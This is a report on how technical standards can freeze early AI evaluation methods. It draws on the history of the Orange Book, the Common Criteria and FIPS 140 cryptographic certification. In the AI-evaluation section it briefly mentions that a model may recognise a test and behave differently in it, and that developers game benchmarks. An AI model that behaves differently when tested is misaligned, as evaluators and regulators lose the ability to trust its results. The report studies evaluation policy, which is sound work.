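# How technical standards can freeze early AI evaluation methods

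## How a test method becomes a rule, and how it can outlive its usefulness

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers use it to compare their models with earlier ones and with competitors' models. Governments increasingly want the results too, as evidence about whether a system is safe to release. Before a government can rely on a test, someone usually has to write it into a guideline, a standard, a code of practice or a law. The test is then a codified method. Ossification occurs when a codified method stays in force after practitioners have a better one.

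Before AI, regulators of computer security, chemicals and cars all wrote test methods into rules and were then stuck with them for years. AI stands out because its test methods are so new when the rule-writing starts.

### The kinds of AI evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues call benchmarking the field's de facto method in *Reality Check* (2025). Evaluators run a model on a static dataset, mostly one question and one answer at a time, often have another language model grade the answers, and post the scores on a leaderboard. Laura Weidinger and colleagues point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that static benchmarks inform release decisions, procurement guidelines and public policy, although they match real use poorly.

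In red teaming, people or programs attack an AI system to find failures, for example by trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Red teaming has no fixed list of questions, so the result depends a lot on who attacks and for how long.

Capability tests measure what a system can do at its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. A low score means little unless the tester worked hard to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, wrote its best-practice document partly to guide outside evaluators through this process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects that developers may increasingly have to account for capabilities that undermine the assessment itself. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

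Human uplift studies compare people who have an AI system's help with people who do not, but the definition of uplift is unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper's definition, which counts any gain in human performance, with that of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which concerns bad actors using AI to carry out harmful tasks. *Principles and Guidelines* also finds virtually no established standards of best practice for evaluating advanced AI.

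Tests of behaviour look at what a system tends to do, such as flatter its user or repeat its training data. Small choices in the design of these tests matter. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment.

These categories overlap. "Benchmark" names a format and "capability" names a subject, so a capability test may well take the form of a benchmark.

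### From guidance to law

A standard is a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves, and it gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes this definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). Many influential documents about AI testing are not standards in this sense.

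Voluntary guidance is the least formal option, and the institute that publishes it can change it at any time. A technical specification is a more formal ISO/IEC document for subjects still under development, with a shorter review period than a full standard. Even a full standard is normally voluntary, but it gains force when a contract, statute or court refers to it.

A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models as a voluntary framework that model providers can adopt to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't adopt the code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

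Harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal, carry even more weight. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a system or model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, states that this presumption applies only after publication in the Journal. Following the standard is formally optional, but a company that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission set common specifications itself under certain conditions, one of which is that the standards bodies did not take up its request.

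NIST recommends performance-based standards, which specify an outcome but not how to achieve it. These give only limited protection against ossification. NIST notes that testing standards would have to supply the metrics for performance-based ones. Even if a rule lets developers choose how to make a model safe, someone still has to check that it is safe, and the test method used to check can become outdated.

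### How a method freezes

A test method starts to become a rule when a committee chooses from the existing methods. The committee writes down a procedure that most members can accept that year, including the dataset, number of attempts and pass mark.

Following the procedure then brings legal safety, so companies adopt it, including some whose own engineers would have picked a different test. Laboratories and auditors hire staff, buy equipment and seek accreditation for this particular test, which gives them a business interest in keeping it. Some of them will sit on the committee that decides whether to revise it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, cite earlier research on how companies have used committee membership and research funding to steer standards, and how powerful companies may favour complex standards because complexity keeps competitors out.

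Meanwhile, after five years of results, a regulator can compare this year's product with every earlier one, and a new method would break the series. This makes the old test valuable regardless of how well it measures anything. A company that prefers a better method at this stage must run both tests or persuade an auditor to accept the new one. The better method may also put the company at a disadvantage by revealing a problem that its competitors never look for.

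A test method can stay in use even if nobody believes it is good. Economists call this path dependence, in which an early choice persists because each person who adopts it makes it harder for the rest to switch. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example, though it is disputed.

A similar lock-in may already have happened in AI research without any law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that several approaches to machine learning faded after the deep learning boom of around 2014 partly because benchmarks suited deep learning, where scores rise reliably with scale. If only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safe choice is to push a proven method a little further. The parallel is suggestive at most, because the argument concerns research methods rather than test methods, and deep learning also won because it worked.

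### What the choice looks like to a developer

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a one in five chance of being able to give serious help with some dangerous task, which the developer would have to report and fix if it knew. The codified test would catch the problem one time in ten. A newer test would catch it eight times in ten but cost an extra €2 million, mostly for convincing the auditor. Finding the problem before release would cost the developer €30 million in delay and repairs. Missing it would cost €10 million on average, because the developer could cite its passing result when the problem came to light.

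With the codified test, the expected cost in millions of euros is 0.2 × (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10) = 2.4. With the better test, it is 2 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10) = 7.2. The developer therefore saves €4.8 million by choosing the worse test. Of that, €2 million is the cost of testing, and €2.8 million arises because the better test is more likely to find a problem, which costs the developer more than missing it.

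| What changes | Codified test (€m) | Better test (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| The better test costs nothing extra | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| A reported problem costs €5m instead of €30m | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Both of these together | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| A missed problem costs €60m if the developer ran only the codified test | 11.4 | 7.2 |

Neither subsidising the better test nor showing leniency to developers who report problems changes the decision by itself, but the two together do. The measure in the bottom row, under which the law protects developers who used the best method available rather than everyone who passed the named test, is enough by itself. With these figures, the decision changes once a missed problem costs a developer who used the codified test more than about €37 million.

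The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) leans this way. Its signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". But with this approach, a developer can no longer be sure in advance which test will satisfy the authority, and that certainty was a large part of the reason for codifying a test.

The example leaves out a lot. Real companies have reputations to lose and employees who care about the answer, and some run tests that no rule requires. Finding a problem also costs a developer less if it can run the better test privately and fix what it finds without having to report it. The calculation includes only the developer's own money and omits harm to other people, so a choice that looks sensible to the company can be bad for everyone else.

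### Out of date, gamed, or missing

A system can pass its test and then do harm because of any of three faults, and each fault needs a different repair. People tend to blame "the test" whichever fault is responsible.

The test may be out of date. It may no longer separate good systems from bad ones, perhaps because of saturation, where the best systems all score near the top. Schwartz and colleagues add that benchmarks can lag behind new abilities, especially on complex tasks where a system acts over many steps. A test can become outdated in these ways without anyone cheating. The fix is to revise the test, and ossification in the strict sense means failing to do so.

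Gaming can make even a new test less useful. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. In its popular version, Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This applies to compliance targets, which are results that a developer must reach or report to satisfy a rule. Leaderboards had the same effect before regulators got involved. Schwartz and colleagues describe developers optimising for the test at the expense of robustness in real use. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can similarly inflate a score without any bad intent.

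Revising a gamed test helps only until developers learn the new version. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time, but secrecy is hard to reconcile with standard-making, which publishes the method. Leaving tests uncodified doesn't solve the problem either. Abdu and Jacobs note that because evaluators agree on so little, a company can pick whichever evaluation suits it. A standard prevents this, but it also gives all developers a fixed target.

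Finally, there may be no test for the risk in question. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators, noting that nobody had designed those benchmarks to measure systemic risks. A JRC report on safety benchmarks describes the tools for testing cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as still in development. Some gaps may be more fundamental. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities within the current paradigm, because failing to draw out an ability does not prove that it is absent. Revising existing tests faster does not help with a risk that none of them measures. Codifying tests can even make matters worse if officials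 treat a pass on a related test as clearance for the unmeasured risk.

### Who has raised the worry

The clearest official warning comes from NIST, whose plan says that a standard developed ahead of the science may turn out unhelpful, counterproductive or technically incoherent. NIST ranked test methods and metrics among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation, but said that red teaming and tests of effects on people in realistic settings might need more work. It put test datasets a tier lower because people must agree on what to test and how before they can agree on a dataset. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) made only minor editorial updates in the plan's April 2025 edition.

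AI companies make this point more bluntly, and they have an interest in doing so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods become "outdated within months". In 2023 it had told the US government that it favoured a top-down set of industry evaluation standards in the long term. The two positions are just about compatible, since the 2025 statement also calls for standards that start light and adapt, but the emphasis has clearly shifted.

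*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft commitment on the share of engineering hours that developers would spend, saying it risked "locking in current approaches to risk assessment". But it also asked the drafters to defer to existing technical standards on security, which it described as the more flexible option. The objection seems to have been at least as much about who set the requirements as about having prescriptive requirements at all.

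Abdu and Jacobs argue that other industries first deliberate over a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it, whereas in AI, evaluations "precede and, rhetorically, replace" the agreed standard. In what they call the "standards metaphor", policymakers treat a benchmark that a company built by itself as if it had come out of a consensus process, which gives the company authority it hasn't earned. They are also wary of the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a US Senate subcommittee that the science of AI testing was in its infancy, which they read as a case for delaying regulation and keeping industry expertise at the centre. The freezing of standards is a side issue for them, though they quote Orr and Kang, who call standards resistant to change and say that a world without them is almost impossible to imagine. Abdu and Jacobs propose settling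 meaningful standards first, with the public represented, and then building the evaluations.

There is a reasonable case for setting standards early. *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, holds that standards are important for making evaluations comparable and replicable, but concedes that common methods need more research. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which concerns a related field, the study of how neural networks work internally, responds to the objection that early standards restrict methods. It argues that a field without early standards may grow too large and varied to organise later, and proposes open drafts that the community keeps revising. This answer works well for guidance but less well for a harmonised standard, because companies want its text to stay stable.

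For now, standards have relatively few AI test methods to freeze. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, describes AI standards work as in its early stages and often behind deployment, and repeats NIST's finding that relatively few projects in the main ISO/IEC committee on AI had focused on measurement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew 730 recommendations from 52 studies of evaluation practice and found far more concern with reporting results than with carrying out tests. It left out the testing of AI agents, where best practices had only begun to form. This evidence suggests that a committee would find it easier to agree on what developers must disclose than on how they must test.

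## Computer security ratings: the Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The US Defense Department published a test for the security of commercial computer systems in 1983, when few people outside a small circle of military researchers had tried to build a secure one. The document, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, became known as the Orange Book because of its orange cover. The department reissued it in 1985, and vendors were still completing evaluations under it in 1999. Steven Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's programme for developing secure software. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) presents this history as a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better security.

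### What the Orange Book rated

By the late 1960s, several people could use one computer at the same time. Military agencies had until then processed secrets on machines in locked vaults, but now they wanted a single machine to hold Top Secret files while people with lower clearances worked on it. In 1972 a panel of experts proposed that a small core of the operating system should check every attempt to reach data. This core, the reference monitor, had to protect itself from tampering and be simple enough to analyse completely.

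The US government first paid contractors to build secure computer systems. In the late 1970s it switched to writing criteria for products that companies already sold. The Orange Book sorted these products into classes, and each class added requirements to those of the class below.

| Class | Main addition | Example the designers gave in 1982 | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | Unevaluated products | – |
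| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Individual log-ins, audit records, clearing of reused storage | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels that the system enforces | A modified Honeywell mainframe system | 28 |
| B2 | Labels throughout the system and a trusted path to the user | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse fully | An abandoned redesign of Multics | 5 |
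| A1 | A formal, mathematical specification of the design | Research systems such as SCOMP | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

The National Computer Security Center (NCSC), part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations. According to NCSC's *Trusted Product Evaluation Questionnaire*, evaluators had to determine whether a product's security features worked as designed and were adequate for the class. The vendor supplied documents to support its case.

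All of this assumed one computer with many users. Schaefer, one of the contributors, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were "explicitly directed to standalone computer systems".

### Fixed words, rising demands

The drafters removed their examples before publication, so evaluators had to interpret the text without them. IBM's RACF, a mainframe add-on that the drafters had listed as a candidate for C2, received only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF not guaranteeing that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. Lipner thinks IBM should have anticipated this problem from the text.

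Other disputes were harder to predict. C2 required access controls over "named objects", but it was unclear whether these included a channel between two running programs. Evaluators and vendors debated such points in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

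The Orange Book asked for little design documentation at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were also insisting on much more, saying they couldn't understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write documents for the evaluators that the vendors' own engineers didn't use. The fixed wording didn't give vendors the certainty that is supposed to be the main benefit of codifying a test, because evaluators were in effect revising the test through their interpretations. Vendors found this process opaque and one-sided.

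The designers also misjudged the market. They expected vendors to start at C2 and move to higher ratings, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Few customers wanted these systems, and in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment strict labelling had proved almost unusable for military email at several classification levels. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Completed evaluations across all classes rose from two in 1987 to 17 in 1994, while work on new systems at B2 and above largely stopped. C2, which the designers had meant as an entry level, had become a compliance target, and vendors had little commercial reason to go beyond it.

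### The rating of Windows NT

A critique on the Information Security News mailing list called the Orange Book "doomed by the advent of client-server computing", in which desktop machines draw on shared servers over a network. Microsoft's Windows NT was client-server software. The NCSC gave version 3.5 a C2 rating in 1995, but according to *C2 Security*, the rating covered the base operating system, and the network component was still under a separate evaluation.

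The NCSC had published the Red Book, an interpretation of the criteria for networks, in 1987, and its *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, Secure Local Area Network* (1990) records the Red Book's use on a commercial product. Yet eight years after the Red Book appeared, the headline rating for a networked operating system still excluded the network. Many buyers hadn't waited for a rating. Lent (1995), in *C2 Certification*, cites a survey that found NT at 23% of federal sites and notes that it had been gaining ground without certification.

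NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its C2 rating in December 1999. This time the evaluators included networking. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* quotes an NSA official who was pleased that the rating applied to the service pack (a bundle of fixes) that Microsoft was then shipping. Less than three months after the rating, Microsoft began selling NT 4.0's successor, Windows 2000.

The rating also applied only to a specific combination of software and hardware. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* lists Service Pack 6a with one additional patch, running on four models of Compaq server. An agency that installed a later patch or bought another maker's server was using a combination the evaluators hadn't examined.

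Microsoft also put the same product through a British evaluation. Microsoft's *ITSEC Rating Confirms Security of Windows NT 4.0* (1999) reports more than a year of testing by UK government experts. They rated NT 4.0 with Service Pack 3, so the two governments had examined different versions.

### From ITSEC to the Common Criteria

The NCSC accepted only US vendors, and other countries responded with their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1990, and the European Commission issued a revised version in 1991. ITSEC rated a product's security features separately from how thoroughly evaluators had checked them. In the British rating for NT, E3/F-C2, "F-C2" described the features and "E3" described the thoroughness of the checks. The Orange Book had bundled the two. *Musings on a Book of Orange*,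 a thirtieth-anniversary reflection, considers the bundles well thought out but says they didn't work well for other kinds of product.

Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic were paying for two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s, the US, Canada and several European countries merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. It separates three things:

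- A protection profile sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Users or governments usually write it.
- A security target sets out what one particular product claims to do and in what environment. The vendor writes it, and may base it on a protection profile.
- An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how much analysis and testing stands behind the claims.

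At EAL1, an evaluator tests the product against its specification and looks at the user guidance. EAL4 adds an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities. EAL7 requires a formal design and is for products in extremely high-risk situations.

This design lets one standard cover both smart cards and databases, but it also lets a product earn a high level for a narrow claim. Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 both received EAL4 certificates, with some additional requirements, under the Controlled Access Protection Profile. That profile assumes that any other computer the system communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the profile as protecting against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The certificate therefore meant that a laboratory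 had checked quite carefully whether Windows could resist casual misuse inside one well-run organisation, so a buyer worried about a determined attacker on the internet learned very little from it.

Vendors could narrow the claim further during the evaluation. GAO explains that if the laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove the feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Shostack observes in *Common Criteria* that no product fails, because vendors can keep coming back in private until they pass, and only the final report is published. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the government technology magazine GCN (2007) that vendors who disliked one evaluator's answer were "walking down the street to a second evaluator". Since every member country accepted every accredited laboratory's results, the most lenient laboratory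 could set the standard for everyone.

Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, put the complaint more simply in GCN: "You are testing the paperwork." This is somewhat unfair to EAL4, which includes that independent search for vulnerabilities. But slides from Common Criteria (2006) show that about half of the 142 evaluations completed in the US were at the lower level, EAL2.

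### The 2006 review: time, cost and missing evidence

From July 2002, US policy required national security systems to use evaluated products. Cryptographic modules had a separate validation programme. GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies. Of the 18 that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, mostly help with purchasing decisions and better documentation. Ten reported difficulties, and all ten said the products on the approved list weren't the latest versions.

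The delays began before testing, as laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents. The programme had 142 products in evaluation in February 2006, up from about 20 in fiscal year 2002. It had lost about ten of the validators who checked the laboratories' work, and training a replacement took 12 to 24 months.

Published durations are hard to compare because vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate, while laboratories counted from the day they signed the contract. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a news report on the review, a Cisco official called 10 to 18 months common, and a laboratory director said that two to four weeks was possible. A lecture, University of Texas at Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, gives typical ranges:

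| Level | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | 4 to 6 months | $100,000 to $170,000 |
| EAL4 | 1 to 2 years | $300,000 to $750,000 |

Some evaluations took far longer. *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, an official US list, includes an EAL2 evaluation that began in June 2005 and was expected to finish in August 2008.

A vendor could ask to have only the changes in a new version validated, which GAO saw as one way to keep the list current. But Audrey Dale, who directed the US programme, told GCN that the programme wanted to evaluate finished products, not ones still in development. This made some delay inevitable. Buyers often had to choose between an outdated evaluated product and a current unevaluated one.

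Nobody knew whether the evaluations made products safer, and an outdated test can survive for a long time if nobody measures what it achieves. Programme officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the programme hadn't collected and analysed data on the flaws its laboratories found, partly because of the laboratories' confidentiality agreements with vendors. Without such data, people with long experience of evaluation disagreed. Jackson (2007) reports in *The Common Criteria* that Richard Smith, a former systems engineer who had worked on product evaluations, thought the schemes did produce more secure products. Lipner writes that once independent researchers began hunting for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others".

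### What the criteria achieved

The strongest evidence that the ratings helped concerns security features. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings for their operating systems, and the controls that C2 required are now common. Lipner accepts this as a partial success, though he leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. Evaluation may also have improved how vendors developed their products, as officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said it had. They had no obvious reason to overstate the benefits of such a costly process, but they were describing their own practices.

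The criteria also gave governments and vendors a shared vocabulary. A purchasing officer could ask for "C2" or "EAL4" without writing a specification from scratch, and a vendor could sell one evaluated product in many countries. By 2015, 17 countries were carrying out Common Criteria evaluations and nine more accepted the results. Lipner counts this cooperation as a clear legacy of the Orange Book but judges that the negatives outweigh the positives. He gives particular weight to the research effort spent on mandatory labels and formal models that few customers used.

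### Two attempts at repair

By 2005, some members of the Common Criteria arrangement had begun to question its effectiveness. They eventually concluded that the detailed examinations, with their design documents, brought no benefit. In early 2014, the US programme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems no longer justified their cost, and that it would test only specific features.

Until a new mutual recognition arrangement in July 2014, members accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. They now accept them only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of experts writes for one type of product. If a profile specifies the tests, two laboratories should do roughly the same work, and a vendor gains less by shopping around for a laboratory. But each profile is also a codified method, and its experts have to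 keep revising it as products and attacks change.

A flaw in certified smart cards exposed a different weakness in 2017. According to the security target, the product generated its encryption keys with a standard algorithm, but it actually used the manufacturer's own unpublished one, which turned out to be vulnerable. The French and German authorities left the certificates in force. The German authority held that it could withdraw a certificate only if it had issued the certificate under a misconception, for example because of wrong evidence. Recertification was possible, but the vendor had to request and pay for it.

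The EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria-based certification scheme, puts more emphasis on what happens after certification. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. It keeps the Common Criteria as the test method and offers two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". Certificates normally last no more than five years, and their holders must monitor and handle vulnerabilities during that time. The scheme also has a procedure for patches, so a vendor can sometimes fix a product without losing its certificate. But the vendor still writes the security target, and a buyer who looks only at the assurance level can still misunderstand what the laboratory tested.

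## Cryptographic modules: FIPS 140 and the cost of revalidation

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the encryption keys. A module can be a chip, a sealed box in a data centre or a code library inside a larger program. Like the C2 rating of Windows NT, a FIPS 140 certificate applies to one exact version. If the vendor repairs the module, the changed version needs revalidation, which means repeating the certification.

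### Who needs a certificate, and how a vendor gets one

US federal agencies are the main buyers of certified modules. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, as archived in September 2020, states that for these agencies, unvalidated cryptography provides no protection and data encrypted with it counts as plain text. The requirement to use validated modules also applies to companies that sell cloud services to the government. Chainguard (2026), a software vendor, also lists banks and healthcare providers as users.

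A vendor first hires an accredited laboratory, which checks the module's algorithms and its source of random numbers, reviews the code and documents, and tests how the module behaves. Hardware at the second of the four security levels or above also undergoes physical tests. The laboratory then sends its report to the validation programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A reviewer there sends back comments, which the laboratory and vendor answer. If the module passes, the programme issues a certificate that normally lasts five years.

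Most of the time it takes to validate a cryptographic module is spent waiting. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a set of slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimates that testing a typical level 1 module takes two to four months and the whole process takes about a year.

### Eighteen years between versions

FIPS 140-1, the first version, dates from the 1990s. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, traces the software requirements of FIPS 140-2 to 2001. NIST issued a request for information about a successor in 2015, according to its *FIPS 140-3 Development*, and the US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019.

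The Federal Register (2019) notice explains that FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, because companies now build and sell cryptography worldwide. It uses the 2012 edition, so the requirements were already seven years old when FIPS 140-3 was issued in 2019. Yet NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes from the previous version. The long gap between versions may therefore have done less harm than one might expect, because encryption algorithms can stay sound for decades and general requirements for protecting keys also become outdated slowly.

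The changeover took another seven years. The programme accepted the first FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020, stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 modules in April 2022 and planned to retire the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates on 21 September 2026. Early in the changeover, NIST warned that the queue for reviews was growing, partly because its limited staff also had to develop the new process.

NIST gave the same retirement date in 2020 and 2025, but many replacements weren't ready. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratories. It gave cloud providers three options:

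- Move to a FIPS 140-3 module that already had a certificate.
- Stay on the retired module and record it as an open vulnerability.
- Move early to the new module, before its certificate arrived, and record that as an open vulnerability.

FedRAMP added that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here".

Retired certificates move to a "historical list", and NIST still supports buying and using these modules for existing systems. But many vendors missed the date. At the end of November, two months later, 181 modules were still in the programme's review process.

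### How a certificate discourages repairs

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a certified module and the vendor writes a fix within a day. The certificate covers only the old version, so the repaired module is uncertified. The vendor must pay a laboratory to examine the change, then wait for the programme's review. Until then, an agency can run the certified version, whose flaw is public, or the repaired version, which officially gives no protection. If most customers will stay with the certified version, the vendor gains little from releasing the fix and may just publish a workaround.

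The programme is strict because a small mistake in the code that generates random numbers can make every key guessable, and nobody would notice in ordinary use. If it approved small changes without close review, it would sometimes approve a disastrous one.

Still, the certified code barely changes. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on Ryan Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, reports that 324 of the 415 FIPS 140-3 modules it covers had no recorded public update after their first validation. Some of these modules may have needed no repair, so the figure doesn't measure neglect directly. Peter Hesse, a reader of the blog, blamed the rules rather than lazy vendors, writing that "[l]eaving the bug alone is the cheap move." He also pointed out that the public lists don't distinguish a module untouched since 2019 from one patched eleven times.

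Hurst sees value in certification, especially for hardware that keeps keys away from the rest of a computer. But he worries that AI tools are getting much better at finding flaws in old code while the certified code stays the same.

### OpenSSL's certified version and its repaired one

OpenSSL is a free code library that programs across the internet use for encryption. Its developers put the code that needs a certificate in a separate module, the FIPS provider. Version 3.1.2 of this module has a FIPS 140-3 certificate that runs until March 2030, which implies that the programme issued it in March 2025.

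OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists publicly catalogued flaws and marks which ones affect the module. By August 2026, it listed 57 flaws that came after the release of version 3.1.2. Six affected the module, one of them only in the newer version 3.6. Three of the other five have catalogue numbers from 2023 or 2024, so version 3.1.2 already had known flaws when it received its certificate.

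One of the three is a timing flaw in a common type of digital signature. An attacker who can measure how long the module takes to sign may learn something about the secret key. OpenSSL fixed this in version 3.1.8, but a customer who needs the certificate has to stay on 3.1.2. OpenSSL advises these customers not to use the module for such signatures if an attacker could be running code in the same data centre, which is hard advice to follow for anyone who rents servers in a public cloud.

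The certified module is only a small part of OpenSSL, which limits the damage. The other 51 flaws were outside it, so a customer could fix them by updating the rest of the library. *OpenSSL and PQC/FIPS support* (Chidambaram, 2026) describes a plan to do this by combining a current 3.5 release of the library with the older 3.1.2 module.

The next certificate took longer than many software projects can wait. OpenSSL 3.5 came out in April 2025 with post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attack by future quantum computers. OpenSSL (2025) announced in October that it had submitted version 3.5.4 for validation. The certificate arrived in November 2026, 19 months after the release. It covers version 3.5.9, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). OpenSSL had fixed two of the listed flaws in 3.5.6 and 3.5.7, so the certified version should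 include fixes that the submitted one lacked. It seems a vendor can sometimes add fixes during the review.

By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 certificates that Hurst examined covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms. Web browsers were already using post-quantum encryption, but organisations legally required to use certified cryptography had to wait for it, even though many of them have more to protect than the average browser user.

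### The queue, and attempts to shorten it

NIST was already reporting a significant backlog in September 2020. In May 2024, the programme announced interim validations, which rely more on the laboratory's work and involve lighter official review. According to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec, these certificates last two years, and a vendor can extend them to five with a further submission. But agencies didn't have to accept them. Lawlor concluded in October 2025 that the measure had not significantly shortened the process.

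Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked for the programme, and he counted only seven certificates issued in August and September 2025. He also described a new plan for narrower, faster reviews of simpler modules, such as level 1 software. The programme hoped to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and clear it by mid-2026.

| Date | Modules in laboratories | Modules in the programme's process |
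|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 243 | 236 |
| July 2026 | 234 | 285 |
| 28–30 November 2026 | 226 | 181 |

The first row comes from Lawlor, the second from FedRAMP and the third from NIST's *IUT List* and *Modules In Process List*. The programme missed its mid-2026 target, but by November the queue was well below its July level.

The wait for a reviewer seems to have fallen much more. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page from a certificate-tracking project, follows an Intel module that joined the queue in June 2025. The module waited 250 days for a review to begin and reached the final stage after 341 days. On the list for 30 November 2026, only 13 of the 172 named modules were waiting for a review to start, and nine had waited less than five weeks. The other four had waited since 2025, possibly because a laboratory must pay a fee before the review can begin. Most of the remaining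 modules were under review or in rounds of comments.

Two post-quantum modules also point to shorter waits:

- The developers of the Go programming language's module had finished algorithm and functional testing when Geomys, the firm that maintains it, reported on progress around February 2026. The certificate came in November, about nine months later.
- CIQ (2026), a Linux company, announced in February that its module had entered the programme's process, and expected a certificate in the second quarter of 2027. What appears to be the same module was on Hurst's list of certified products by early December 2026.

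The faster reviews are the most likely explanation, since these changes followed their introduction. But nobody has published a comparison that separates their effect from other causes, such as the rush to submit before the September deadline. Delays in the laboratories have barely changed. Microsoft's main encryption library for the 24H2 version of Windows 11 joined the laboratory list in April 2025 and was still on it in November 2026. Vendors can join that list as soon as they have a contract and the module is at the laboratory, so they may be causing some of the delay themselves.

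Automation has helped most with algorithm testing. A server sends the module a set of inputs and checks its outputs against the correct answers. It can run these tests at any hour and repeat them after every patch. The rest of a validation still depends on people reading documents. NIST and several companies are trying to automate this part too, by having laboratories submit their evidence in a form that software can check. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) published a draft guide, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, in April, and NIST's *New Publication* invited comments until June. The project was still a pilot in late 2025, so it probably contributed little to the shorter queue.

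The programme also has a less demanding process for changes to a certified module, and the certificate keeps its original expiry date. NIST still accepted some of these submissions for FIPS 140-2 modules after it stopped accepting new modules under that standard. By October 2025, according to Lawlor, vendors could no longer submit FIPS 140-2 modules for revalidation. The certificates had almost a year left, and a vendor that found a flaw during that year had no way to certify the fix.

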